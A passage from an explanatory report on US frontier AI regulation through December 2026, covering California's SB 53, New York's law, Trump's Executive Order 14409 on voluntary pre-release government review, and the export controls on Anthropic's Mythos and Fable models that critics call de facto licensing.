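SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and large developers face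 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This fixes two weaknesses in Biden's design, because the public can read the frameworks and a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law. But each company still writes its own framework, and a vague one is easier to obey.

New York's original bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since passed its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than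 detailed rules can follow.

### Thirty days of voluntary review

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump administration officials then began to discuss having the government examine such models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that the idea dates from the Biden years and that some of these officials had mocked it. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the reviews to approving "an FDA drug", according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

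Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned him that even voluntary vetting would work as a license in practice and slow companies down. Trump put off signing his AI executive order. The version he later approved cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

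The text of Executive Order 14409, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
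4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses in important systems.

Section 3(c) adds that none of this authorizes a mandatory license, "preclearance" or permit.

| | Biden's order | California's law | Trump's 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Mainly those above 10^26 operations | Those above 10^26 operations | Those that pass a classified hacking test |
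| What developers do | Report plans, security and test results | Publish safety information; report incidents | Offer early access |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who tests the model | The developer | The developer | The government |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

Trump's order lets officials examine the model themselves instead of trusting the developer's results, which is an important improvement on Biden's. But it is also narrower, because its test covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not qualify.

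### When a voluntary system stops being voluntary

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, Anthropic's public model. Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable, which resulted in everyone losing access. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the controls were apparently prompted by an Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Officials had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous.

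Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limited release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, then cited two people who said officials were choosing which companies could use new models early. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases.

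That denial is hard to reconcile with what happened to Anthropic. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that no company could treat the program as voluntary after seeing a competitor lose its product. The center opposes Trump on most issues, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to his technology policy, reached the same conclusion.

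The legal basis was also weak. The Harvard Law Review calls export-control law a "strained fit" for restricting a model this way. Congress wrote that law to control goods and technology going abroad, but officials used it to cut off Americans' access to a chatbot as well.

These events change the 2023 debate over licensing. The industry's fear was partly justified, because government review did become something like permission. But this happened under an order that expressly ruled out licensing, and Biden's reporting rules played no part. The James Madison Institute had warned in May 2026 that any regulatory "choke point" would become a political tool for a later administration. The Fable case suggests that officials can create a choke point even without a licensing law. Under a good licensing law, Anthropic would at least have known what standard it had failed, how long the decision would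 take and where to appeal.

### Where things stood in December 2026

An official told CBS News in August that the framework for voluntary review was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it. It was still secret on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and there is no sign that it has been published since.

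Some details of the framework have leaked. It was to exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Because large companies got to read the framework and most open-source developers did not, Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that its secrecy favors incumbents. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish it. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers have criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

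Anthropic's models did return, and Epoch AI lists a newer version, Fable 5.2, as released on 9 November. Congress has bills on the subject, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, but does not appear to have passed any law on licensing or reporting for advanced models. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since December 2025, Trump has been trying to get Congress to override state AI laws that conflict with his policy. If Congress did so without replacing them, developers would have fewer binding duties to disclose than they had under Biden's 2023 order.
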